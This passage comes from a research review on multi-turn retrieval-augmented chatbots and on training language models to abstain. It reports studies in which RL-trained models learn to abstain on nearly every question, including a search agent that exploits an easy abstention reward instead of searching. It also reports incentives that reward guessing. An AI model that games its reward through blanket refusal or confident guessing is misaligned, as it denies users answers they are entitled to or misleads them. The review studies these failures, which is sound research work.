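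Even deleting the model's old replies can work well. Zheng and colleagues took finished conversations from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, deleted all its earlier replies and had it write the last one again. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths, from 16.8% to 54.5% on tool calls, and by about 5 points on database queries and Python. Their trained model scored 46.8% on tool calls, lower than the untrained model with its old replies deleted, though the scoring differed slightly. Deletion does not reliably help this much. In the earlier experiment, replacing old replies with "Acknowledged" helped much less.

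*Found in Conversation* therefore provides good evidence against deferral prompts and gates, at least for models of this size, but little against inference-time methods in general. The researchers object that context-manipulation methods add delay and depend on the wording of their prompts. These are real drawbacks, but they have to be weighed against the expense of training. Training may also have an advantage that the sharded test can't measure, because the model still sees the whole conversation and so can understand a user who refers to an earlier reply.

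### A small test and a cooperative user

With only 103 maths problems, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points. Zheng and colleagues used 1,319 problems, and their version of self-distillation raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70.5% to 82.5%. With the same number of training steps, SFT reached 72.1%, GRPO 73.2% and RLSTA, the method with single-turn anchors, 77.0%. The self-distillation method also trains the intermediate replies. Its teacher is a copy of the model that sees the user's messages so far but none of the earlier replies. Without training on intermediate replies, the average over four tasks fell by 4.5 points.

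The simulated user is a more serious limitation, because it never corrects an earlier statement. *Found in Conversation* reports an additional test in which the user gives false values and corrects them later, for instance by pricing a pair of shoes at $250 and then at $320. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, against 71.0% on the same problems without the errors. This is encouraging, but the test covers only 20 problems, and without the original model's score it isn't clear how much of that robustness comes from training.

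Chen and colleagues trained four models by self-distillation to handle users who change their minds. The teacher receives the revised task if the user accepts a change and the original task if the user rejects it. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 59.4% when the user proposed no change, from 41.0% to 50.9% when the user accepted one, and from 31.5% to 38.6% when the user rejected one. SFT did about as well on rejected changes, at 39.1%. On maths problems with a rejected change, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

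Even on ordinary sharded maths, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 64.1% to 66.0%, while Lin and colleagues gained 16.5 points with the same model. One difference is that Chen and colleagues started from 500 candidate problems per task, while Lin and colleagues used 6,000 maths conversations.

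## Answering from a document collection over many turns

In the sharded tests, the user eventually supplies every fact the model needs. A customer-service chatbot, however, usually has to find its facts in a document collection too large to fit in its context, and each new question may need a different passage. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this setting, built from 110 conversations that average 7.7 turns. The documents are Wikipedia articles, posts from a finance forum, US government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

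Thirteen annotators wrote the conversations while using a working chatbot. At each turn they asked a question, corrected the set of passages the chatbot had found and, in 92% of turns, repaired its answer. Each question, together with the conversation before it, became one of 842 test tasks. A tested model therefore receives a corrected history instead of its own earlier replies.

### One question through five steps

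In one MTRAG conversation, a user asks where the comic-book character Doctor Strange gets his powers, then whether he always had them and what he was before. The third question is "how many films does he appear in". A typical system answers a follow-up question like this in five steps, and each can fail.

1. It rewrites the question so that it stands alone, because a search engine can't tell who "he" is. The right rewrite asks how many films Doctor Strange appears in. But the previous answer also mentions his teacher, the Ancient One, and a careless rewriter could pick the wrong character.
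2. It retrieves passages. Two of the three passages in this task list his screen appearances. The third is about comics, including *The Amazing Spider-Man*, which is also the title of a film.
3. It decides whether the passages answer the question. These name several films but give no total, so they support only a partial answer. A system could wrongly refuse to answer or wrongly present its own count as complete.
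4. It writes the answer. GPT-4o listed *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, a real film that none of the passages mentions. The answer is true on this point but not grounded.
5. It cites its sources. A citation of the comics passage could seem to support *The Amazing Spider-Man* as one of his films.

The annotators make that last mistake in their reference answer, which lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* among the films. Some of MTRAG's scores measure similarity to the annotators' reference answers, so small differences between systems mean little.

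### Finding the passages

Katsis and colleagues first tried using the conversation as the search query. This kept retrieving the same passages, and including even a few earlier turns gave worse results than searching with the latest question alone. Handa and Azad searched with all the user's messages, but those messages were parts of a single question, whereas users in MTRAG move on to new questions.

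Rewriting the latest question worked better. The table shows recall, here the percentage of relevant passages that appear in the first five results, for the original question and then for the rewritten one. The second column comes from *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor with 666 tasks and added documents from banks and telecom companies.

| Search method | MTRAG | MTRAG-UN |
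|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 20 → 25 | 29 → 36 |
| BGE-base, which compares meanings | 30 → 37 | 25 → 38 |
| Elser, which adds related terms | 49 → 52 | 40 → 49 |

The gains are larger on MTRAG-UN partly because 46% of its questions depend on earlier turns, compared with 18% in MTRAG. MTRAG-UN also used a newer model, GPT-OSS 20B, to rewrite the questions. With Elser, rewriting raised recall from 39% to 52% on questions that depend on earlier turns and from 40% to 46% on those that don't, so even a question that makes sense alone may benefit from a few words of context.

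Rewriting later questions doesn't make them as easy to search for as first questions. On MTRAG, Elser with rewriting found 89% of the relevant passages for first questions and 47% for later ones. Unclear references explain very little of this gap, because recall was only 48% even for later questions that didn't depend on earlier turns.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the benchmark. First questions came from existing question sets or from documents the annotators had been given, so a matching passage was likely to exist. For later questions, the annotators could search for extra passages using any terms, including words from the answer. A search based on the question alone may miss those passages. On MTRAG-UN, the bank and telecom documents were the hardest to search, with recall of 32% and 39% against an average of 52% elsewhere. The right page is hard to pick out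 because different companies have near-identical pages about checking accounts or credit cards.

Models also wrote less faithful answers later in the conversation, even when they received the right passages. A model judge estimated how well the passages supported each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.86 on first questions to 0.74 on later ones, and Mixtral 8x22B's fell from 0.82 to 0.58. The score for human-written answers fell only from 0.89 to 0.86, so it is possible to answer later questions almost as faithfully as first ones.

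Answers may become less grounded in later turns partly because models move from restating documents to interpreting them. For *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people labeled 2,516 sentences from conversations about supplied documents. Inferences, explanations and opinions made up 15% of the statements in the first turns and 50% in the last. Models hallucinated 4.6 times as often in these statements as in statements of fact. The hallucinations counted include plausible speculation that the document doesn't support, and the models are from the GPT-4 era.

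### Questions the documents can't answer

Fifty-five of MTRAG's questions have no answer in the documents. In the simplest version of the test, the model gets no passages for these questions and is told to say that it has no specific information if the documents don't contain the answer. The table shows how often models said this, and how faithful their answers were on answerable questions, for which they received the right passages.

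| Source of the answers | Faithfulness, answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.88 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.79 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.68 | 0% |

GPT-4o declined only 11 of the 55 questions and answered the rest from memory or from the conversation. Partial refusals count as failures here, which makes the models look somewhat worse. Llama 3.1 70B has a higher figure, but it also declined many questions it could have answered, so the figure doesn't show better judgement.

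Some newer models handle unanswerable questions better. Rosenthal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models often responded to these with "I don't know". They called this a stark improvement over the results on MTRAG, where no model had handled such questions well. Most of the other models they tested still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

MTRAG-UN also contains underspecified questions, such as one about a fast food chain that the user doesn't name. A good reply lists the likely options or asks which one the user means. All the models did poorly. They usually answered one plausible reading of the question, although the prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification. The documents contain an answer to each reading, so a check that only looks for supporting passages wouldn't stop the model from guessing.

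MTRAG was also the basis of a public competition, SemEval-2026 Task 8, with separate tracks for retrieval, for answering from supplied passages and for the whole process. According to *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), the whole-process track ranked systems by the harmonic mean of several measures of quality and faithfulness. One low score reduces a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. In that track, *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) used GPT-5 both to rewrite questions and to answer them. It searched three-sentence pieces, then ranked the longer passages containing them by their best-matching piece.

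*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the system that placed first among 26 teams in the track with supplied passages. Most of the system used no new training. Seven models answered each question under two prompts, and GPT-4o-mini picked one of the answers. The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the best baseline, and beat each of the seven models used alone. The gain is large, but each reply requires many drafts.

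### When the model writes its own history

MTRAG uses corrected conversation histories, so it doesn't measure the damage that a model's earlier errors can do. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage with 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each asked at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. People wrote or edited the user's questions, but the model being tested writes all the replies.

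The researchers broke each final answer into individual statements and compared them with a reference answer. Their factual score combines the share of statements that the reference supports with the share of reference facts that the answer covers. True statements that go beyond the reference also lower this score, so a low score doesn't mean that most of an answer is false. The hallucination score counts only contradictions of the reference, so it misses invented details that the reference doesn't cover.

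Most models scored worse in conversation than when they answered the final question alone. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factual score fell from 19.9 to 17.7, and the hallucination score rose from 3.5 to 3.8. The model also used 544 tokens per correct fact, up from 367.

Chen and colleagues tested whether errors in the history were to blame by replacing the model's earlier replies in 100 finance conversations with answers that people had checked against evidence. Qwen-2.5-7B then did better than it had with no conversation history. In another test, they altered the turn before the final question in 85 cases where GPT-4o knew the answer well. A correct but irrelevant reply did some harm, an irrelevant error did more, and an error about the same subject did the most. The invented processing time in the refund conversation is this last kind of error.

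Retrieval made a far larger difference than the conversation did. Chen and colleagues tested four ways of giving Qwen-2.5-7B retrieved passages, and the table compares each with no retrieval. Higher factual scores and lower hallucination scores are better.

| Set-up | Factual score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Single question, no retrieval | 19.9 | 3.5 |
| Conversation, no retrieval | 17.7 | 3.8 |
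| Single question, with retrieval | 40.8 | 1.9 |
| Conversation, search on the final question only | 40.2 | 2.3 |
| Conversation, search on each question | 41.0 | 2.0 |
| Conversation, one final search with the whole dialogue | 39.7 | 2.6 |
| Conversation, search at each turn with the whole history | 37.8 | 2.4 |

It is safer to conclude that good passages almost eliminated the loss from conversation than that they reversed it. The researchers say that searching on each question reverses the loss, but the evidence for a reversal is thin. The factual score is only 0.2 points above the single-question score with retrieval, and the hallucination score is slightly worse. Searching at every turn added only 0.8 points over a single search at the end, and using the whole history as the query did worse, as it had on MTRAG.

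Cleaning the history helped much less, since it can't supply facts the model doesn't know. With Qwen-2.5-32B, having the model select the useful parts of the conversation raised the factual score from 22.1 to 24.1, and a summary raised it to 24.0. Neither lowered the hallucination score. Asking the model to refine its own answer lowered the hallucination score from 3.1 to 2.9, but also cut the factual score to 19.8.

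### Making the model prefer the document

A model can have the right passage in its context and still answer from memory. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a document that lists three World Cup wins for Argentina, in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA, whose training data was older, still answered that Argentina had won two.

Their remedy was context-aware decoding, the method from the refund example that favours tokens the document makes more likely. In their version, a single number, a, sets its strength:

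new probability of a token ∝ P_with(token)^(1+a) / P_without(token)^a

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. With a = 0 this is ordinary decoding, and a larger a gives the document more influence. Suppose the document's answer, "three", has a probability of 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it, while the remembered answer, "two", has 0.6 and 0.9. With a = 1, the results are

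three: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

two: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4

The document made "three" four times as likely, but still less likely than "two". After scaling, "three" has a probability of 0.8 and "two" has 0.2, so the change caused by the document now determines the answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of questions whose supporting passages have a different name in place of the true answer. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. The gain was much smaller for FLAN-T5 11B, which was already trained to follow instructions: it rose from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model having trained on the same questions.

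Later tests suggest a more general problem. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested the method on six newer instruction-following models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Average scores rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had memorized but fell by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On ordinary passages, 7.1% of the answers that were right without the method became wrong with it. Based on these averages, the method raises the overall score only if more than about 21% of the questions involve a passage that contradicts the model's memory. Such passages may be common for a shop's chatbot if the shop has unusual policies, but rare for a chatbot that answers from an encyclopedia.

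The formula can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a passage lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.7 and raises that of a wrong one from 0.05 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding still favours the right answer, but context-aware decoding with a = 1 gives the wrong one a probability of 0.78. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports an error of this sort on a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor, Richard Harris, died. The model could answer Michael Gambon without the passage, and the passage also named him, but context-aware decoding produced Harris.

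Tao and Agrawal therefore choose between the two sets of probabilities at each token. If the two sets nearly agree and the model is confident without the passage, the system ignores the passage. If the model is confident with the passage, the system uses those probabilities unchanged. It combines the two only when neither rule applies, which was rare. This protects correct answers but isn't designed to keep answers grounded. A customer-service chatbot that answers from memory could give the usual refund period instead of the shop's.

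Lee and colleagues keep the contrast but change what the model compares. One comparison replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. Another keeps the instruction but swaps in the passage from a different question. Each gets its own strength:

score = log P + 1.0 · (log P − log P_ignore) + 0.5 · (log P − log P_swapped)

This method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it made 3.7% of the previously correct answers on ordinary passages wrong. When a passage lacked the answer, the models replied "unknown" 50.0% of the time, up from 44.1%. The method requires running the model a third time for every token.

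All of these tests use single questions, so we don't know how well the methods work in conversation. If a conversation already contains an invented figure, the model will see it both with and without the document, so the formula should discount it much as it discounts a memorized one. But if the document has no competing figure, the model may still repeat the invented one. The methods also need the model's token probabilities, and Tao and Agrawal couldn't run them on GPT-5.2 because its interface doesn't provide these.

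### Training adapters for the steps

Developers can also train a model for individual steps. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) released adapters for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B that rewrite questions, judge whether the passages answer them and add citations. The software switches on each adapter for its step, and the unmodified Granite model writes the answer.

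The evidence for training is clearest for answerability, because the researchers compared the adapter with the same model under an ordinary prompt. On MTRAG questions with five retrieved passages each, prompted Granite recognized 8% of the unanswerable questions, and the adapter recognized 37%. However, the share of answerable questions treated as answerable fell from 97% with the prompt to 88% with the adapter. In a separate MTRAG test with supplied documents, the adapter recognized 89% of unanswerable questions. Retrieved passages are probably harder to judge because they tend to be on topic even when they lack the answer.

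The rewriting adapter raised recall among the first five results from 49% to 56%, the same as human rewrites. On questions that depend on earlier turns, it raised recall from 26% to 44%, compared with 48% for human rewrites. A prompted model reached 52% overall and 36% on dependent questions, but that model was Mixtral 8x7B, so training may not explain the whole difference. The adapters also had some advantage on the MTRAG benchmark because the rewriting adapter was trained on conversations about its cloud documentation, and the answerability adapter on conversations about its government pages.

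Danilevsky and colleagues then combined the two adapters. Their joint score gives a response 1 point if it correctly declines a question, its faithfulness score if it answers an answerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table uses a scale from 0 to 100. For each type of question, F1 combines the share the system recognized with how often it was right when it assigned that type.

| Adapters in use | F1, unanswerable | F1, answerable | Faithfulness | Joint score |
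|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 76 | 75 | 50 |
| Rewriting | 12 | 82 | 78 | 57 |
| Answerability | 47 | 77 | 70 | 57 |
| Both | 42 | 82 | 73 | 61 |

Each adapter alone added 7 points to the joint score, and together they added 11. Better retrieval and better refusal therefore fix partly different failures. The answerability adapter lowered the faithfulness score by declining some questions that the passages did answer, so it would have looked harmful if faithfulness were the only measure.

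For citations, the researchers compared the adapter with larger prompted models instead of prompted Granite. At identifying which passage supports each sentence, it scored 59.8 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 59.7. The adapter did much better at finding the exact supporting sentences in long documents, scoring 74.3 against Llama's 49.7 on one set of questions and 65.4 against 30.2 on another. But Llama had to write its answer and cite at the same time, while the adapter added citations to Llama's finished answers. Some of the gain may come from making citation a separate step, which could also be done with a prompt.

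Training can also teach the answering model about a field. *KnowMT-Bench* includes two specialist models based on Qwen-2.5-7B. In medical conversations, HuatuoGPT raised the factual score from 27.4 to 33.9 and cut the hallucination score from 2.2 to 1.4. In finance conversations, Fin-R1 lowered the factual score from 14.6 to 13.4 and raised the hallucination score from 2.1 to 3.5. Retrieval added more than 20 points to the same base model's factual score across all three fields without changing its weights.

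## Training models to say they do not know

When the documents don't contain an answer, as in turn 2 of the refund conversation, models often give one anyway, even when instructed to abstain. Several research groups have therefore used RL to train models to abstain, giving abstention its own reward. Nearly all of their evidence comes from single questions, not conversations.

### Why guessing pays

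*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains, so guessing gives a higher expected score however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, which favours models that guess.

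A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect

score for answering = p − (1 − p) · L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, answering pays above 50% confidence. To move the threshold to t, the penalty has to be t / (1 − t), which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for one of 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

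Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question, so that a model could guess where errors are harmless and otherwise abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini gave more correct answers than o4-mini, presumably because it guessed when the rule allowed it. Some models can therefore adjust how often they abstain without new training.

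The researchers also tested an inference-time check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; if not, it abstained. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so the check would lower their rank on a leaderboard based on accuracy. The check needs three model calls per question, and a model that invents the same answer twice still passes.

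### What ordinary RL does to abstention

RL with verifiable rewards usually encourages guessing, as the exam does. If GRPO rewards only correct answers, an abstention always gets the lowest reward in its group. Its advantage is therefore zero or negative, so training can only make abstention rarer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models on competition maths with PPO and compared how often the models declined unanswerable questions before and after. Every model declined fewer questions after training on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. RLAAR's training had a similar side effect when it included no unsolvable conversations.

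The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, in which OpenAI's o3-mini had deleted essential information or made it vague. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary RL. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on primary-school maths, and 50% instead of 57% on problems from a 2023 maths competition. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

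The same Qwen model declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, compared with 9% after ordinary RL. Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were maths problems, and a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on this test. To show that the model can tell answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones, they would also need to measure how often it declines the answerable ones.

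### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with Kalai and colleagues' simplest penalty. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a language model judges correctness. The comparison method, binary RL, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

Suppose the model writes four replies to a question, three of them wrong and one an abstention. Under the binary reward, all four get −1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Under the three-way reward, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstention gets 0. As in the earlier GRPO example, one reply scores a point more than the other three, so the abstention has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions.

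Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. Their baselines include binary RL, prompting, SFT on the correct answers, and R-Tuning, a form of SFT that teaches abstention. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was correct. The table gives the average percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining replies are abstentions.

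| Method | Correct, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Correct, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Binary RL | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

Without retrieval, TruthRL made fewer than half as many errors as the prompted model and was only about one point less accurate. With retrieval, it gave fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than prompting. Binary RL is a fairer comparison because it uses the same algorithm. TruthRL gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers than binary RL, but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. Binary RL almost eliminated abstention in both settings, yet with retrieval it still made fewer errors than prompting because it answered so many more questions correctly. Ordinary RL can therefore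 reduce abstention without increasing wrong answers.

Retrieval by itself raised the prompted model's share of correct answers by 5.6 percentage points. It also raised the share of wrong answers by one point, because the model abstained less often when it had passages to read.

Raising the reward for abstaining also makes the model abstain more often, roughly as expected from the threshold argument. If an abstention earns *a* instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above (1 + *a*) / 2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With these rewards, Llama abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions with retrieval, and answered 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% wrongly. Wei and colleagues call the reward of 0 the best balance, but they measure balance as correct minus wrong answers, which is also the score that this setting trains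 the model to maximize.

After training on factual questions, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems on a test of school maths, while TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved slightly more than the original model. R-Tuning, the SFT method, had apparently taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. DPO on the four question sets with retrieval left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating DPO with new pairs collected from the updated model lowered this to 31.7% in the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

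How answers are graded in training matters as much as the reward. When simple rules graded the answers instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. Such rules may reject correct answers with unexpected wording, so that the model is rarely rewarded for answering. TruthRL helps larger models less, since they make fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG, it cut wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 26.4% to 17.3% for one with 70 billion.

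### When the model abstains too much

Under this reward, groups like the one with three wrong answers can also teach a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used TruthRL's reward to train models to answer questions from memory. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Early in training, among the groups that affect how often a model abstains, the most common had wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Each such group makes abstention more likely, and a model that has stopped attempting a question can no longer learn to answer it. With small training batches, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then equal, so training could no longer change the model.

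Their remedy, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on whether any reply in the group is correct. If at least one is, the question counts as one the model can answer, and an abstention earns −1, like a wrong answer. If none is, an abstention earns +1. The table gives the advantage of a single abstention in a group of four under each reward.

| The other three replies | Binary reward | TruthRL | KARL |
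|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| One correct, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Two correct, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| Three correct | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

TruthRL favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, consistent with a 50% threshold, while KARL discourages abstention if even one answer is correct. But KARL's reward still favours abstention when all the answers are wrong, so it doesn't prevent the early collapse on its own.

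Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a binary reward, under which groups without a correct answer have no effect. The model can then improve at answering without forgetting how to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Using only the binary reward in the first stage fails because the model stops abstaining entirely, so the second stage has no abstentions to reward.

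These are the results on NaturalQuestions, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Binary RL | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

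The models learned to answer much less with TruthRL's reward than binary RL shows they could. KARL recovered some of that loss but also made more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better if an error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Qwen, that threshold is about 0.75. Gao and colleagues report that KARL is the most reliable method on every test set, but their reliability score penalizes frequent abstention heavily. A shop whose customers plan their rent around the chatbot's answers might reasonably prefer TruthRL's reward.

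### How a model can stop answering questions it knows

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse why a model that has become too cautious may stay that way. They describe the decision to answer with a number v, where σ(v) is the probability P that the model answers. If it would be right with probability q and an error costs L, then

expected reward = P · [q − (1 − q) · L]

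Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this expression, which is

slope = P · (1 − P) · [q − (1 − q) · L]

RL usually includes an anchor, a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Developers might expect it to pull the model back towards answering, but its pull contains the same factor:

pull of the anchor = β · P · (1 − P) · (v_original − v)

where β is the anchor's strength. At P = 0.5 the shared factor is 0.25, and at P = 0.001 it is about 0.001. The reward and the anchor therefore lose their effect together as the model stops answering.

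The same weights affect all questions, so pressure to abstain on hard ones can spread to easy ones. If the model decided separately for each question, it would abstain only on those it tends to get wrong. The analysis predicts a collapse when abstention spreads and answering every question would lose points on average.

GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three replies in a group are abstentions, which earn 0, and the fourth is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A correct answer in its place would have an advantage of +1.73. When answers are this rare, training therefore favours answering above 50% confidence, whatever threshold the developer intended. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so the model learns to answer questions it should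 decline, those where its confidence is between 50% and 82%.

To test the predicted collapse, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to less than 0.01 on 500 easy questions it had not been trained on. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. Their RL algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the collapse.

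In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is in practice, because the researchers designed the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse.

The analysis also suggests why TruthRL succeeded in its original test but did worse in Gao and colleagues' version. With retrieval, the untrained Llama got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong, so the rewards and penalties for answering everything roughly balanced. When it answered NaturalQuestions from memory, it got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. TruthRL also uses a penalty of 1, and at that value it makes no difference that GRPO cancels the penalty.

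Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. In their experiments the reward was

reward = 2 · correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term makes honest confidence the best policy. If the model is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 earns an average of 0.79 from the last two terms, and reporting 1 earns only 0.70. Without the first term, though, the model could earn the maximum by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

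After training, the operator sets a threshold, and the system shows only answers whose confidence exceeds it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they haven't shown that a model could report it as reliably in words. The proposal combines training, which supplies the confidence, with an inference-time rule that decides when to abstain. A shop could require more confidence for refund dates than for packing advice without retraining the model.

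### Abstention after searching

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent, a model that can send several queries before it answers. It searched Wikipedia to answer questions that require combining several facts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value r for abstaining. By the threshold argument, an agent with r = 0.05 should abstain only when its answer has less than a 5% chance of being correct. But when RL began from the standard model, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

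The researchers attribute this to the agent exploiting an easy reward, since refusing takes less effort than searching. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably also contributes. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, a reward of 0.05 gives the abstention an advantage of 1.73, the same as a reward of 0.9 would.

A fixed reward was less damaging when the agent had first learned to search by SFT on 5,000 example searches, but it still reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for each question separately. Before this training they estimate p, the model's chance of answering the question correctly, and the starting reward for abstaining is

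reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values encourage answering. For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.7 with γ = 1, which is higher than the expected reward for answering. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining falls to about 0.21, and answering has the higher expected reward. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than these estimates predict and raises it if the model abstains less often.

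The table compares the rewards in agents that started with SFT. Precision is the percentage of attempted answers that were correct.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 73.8 |

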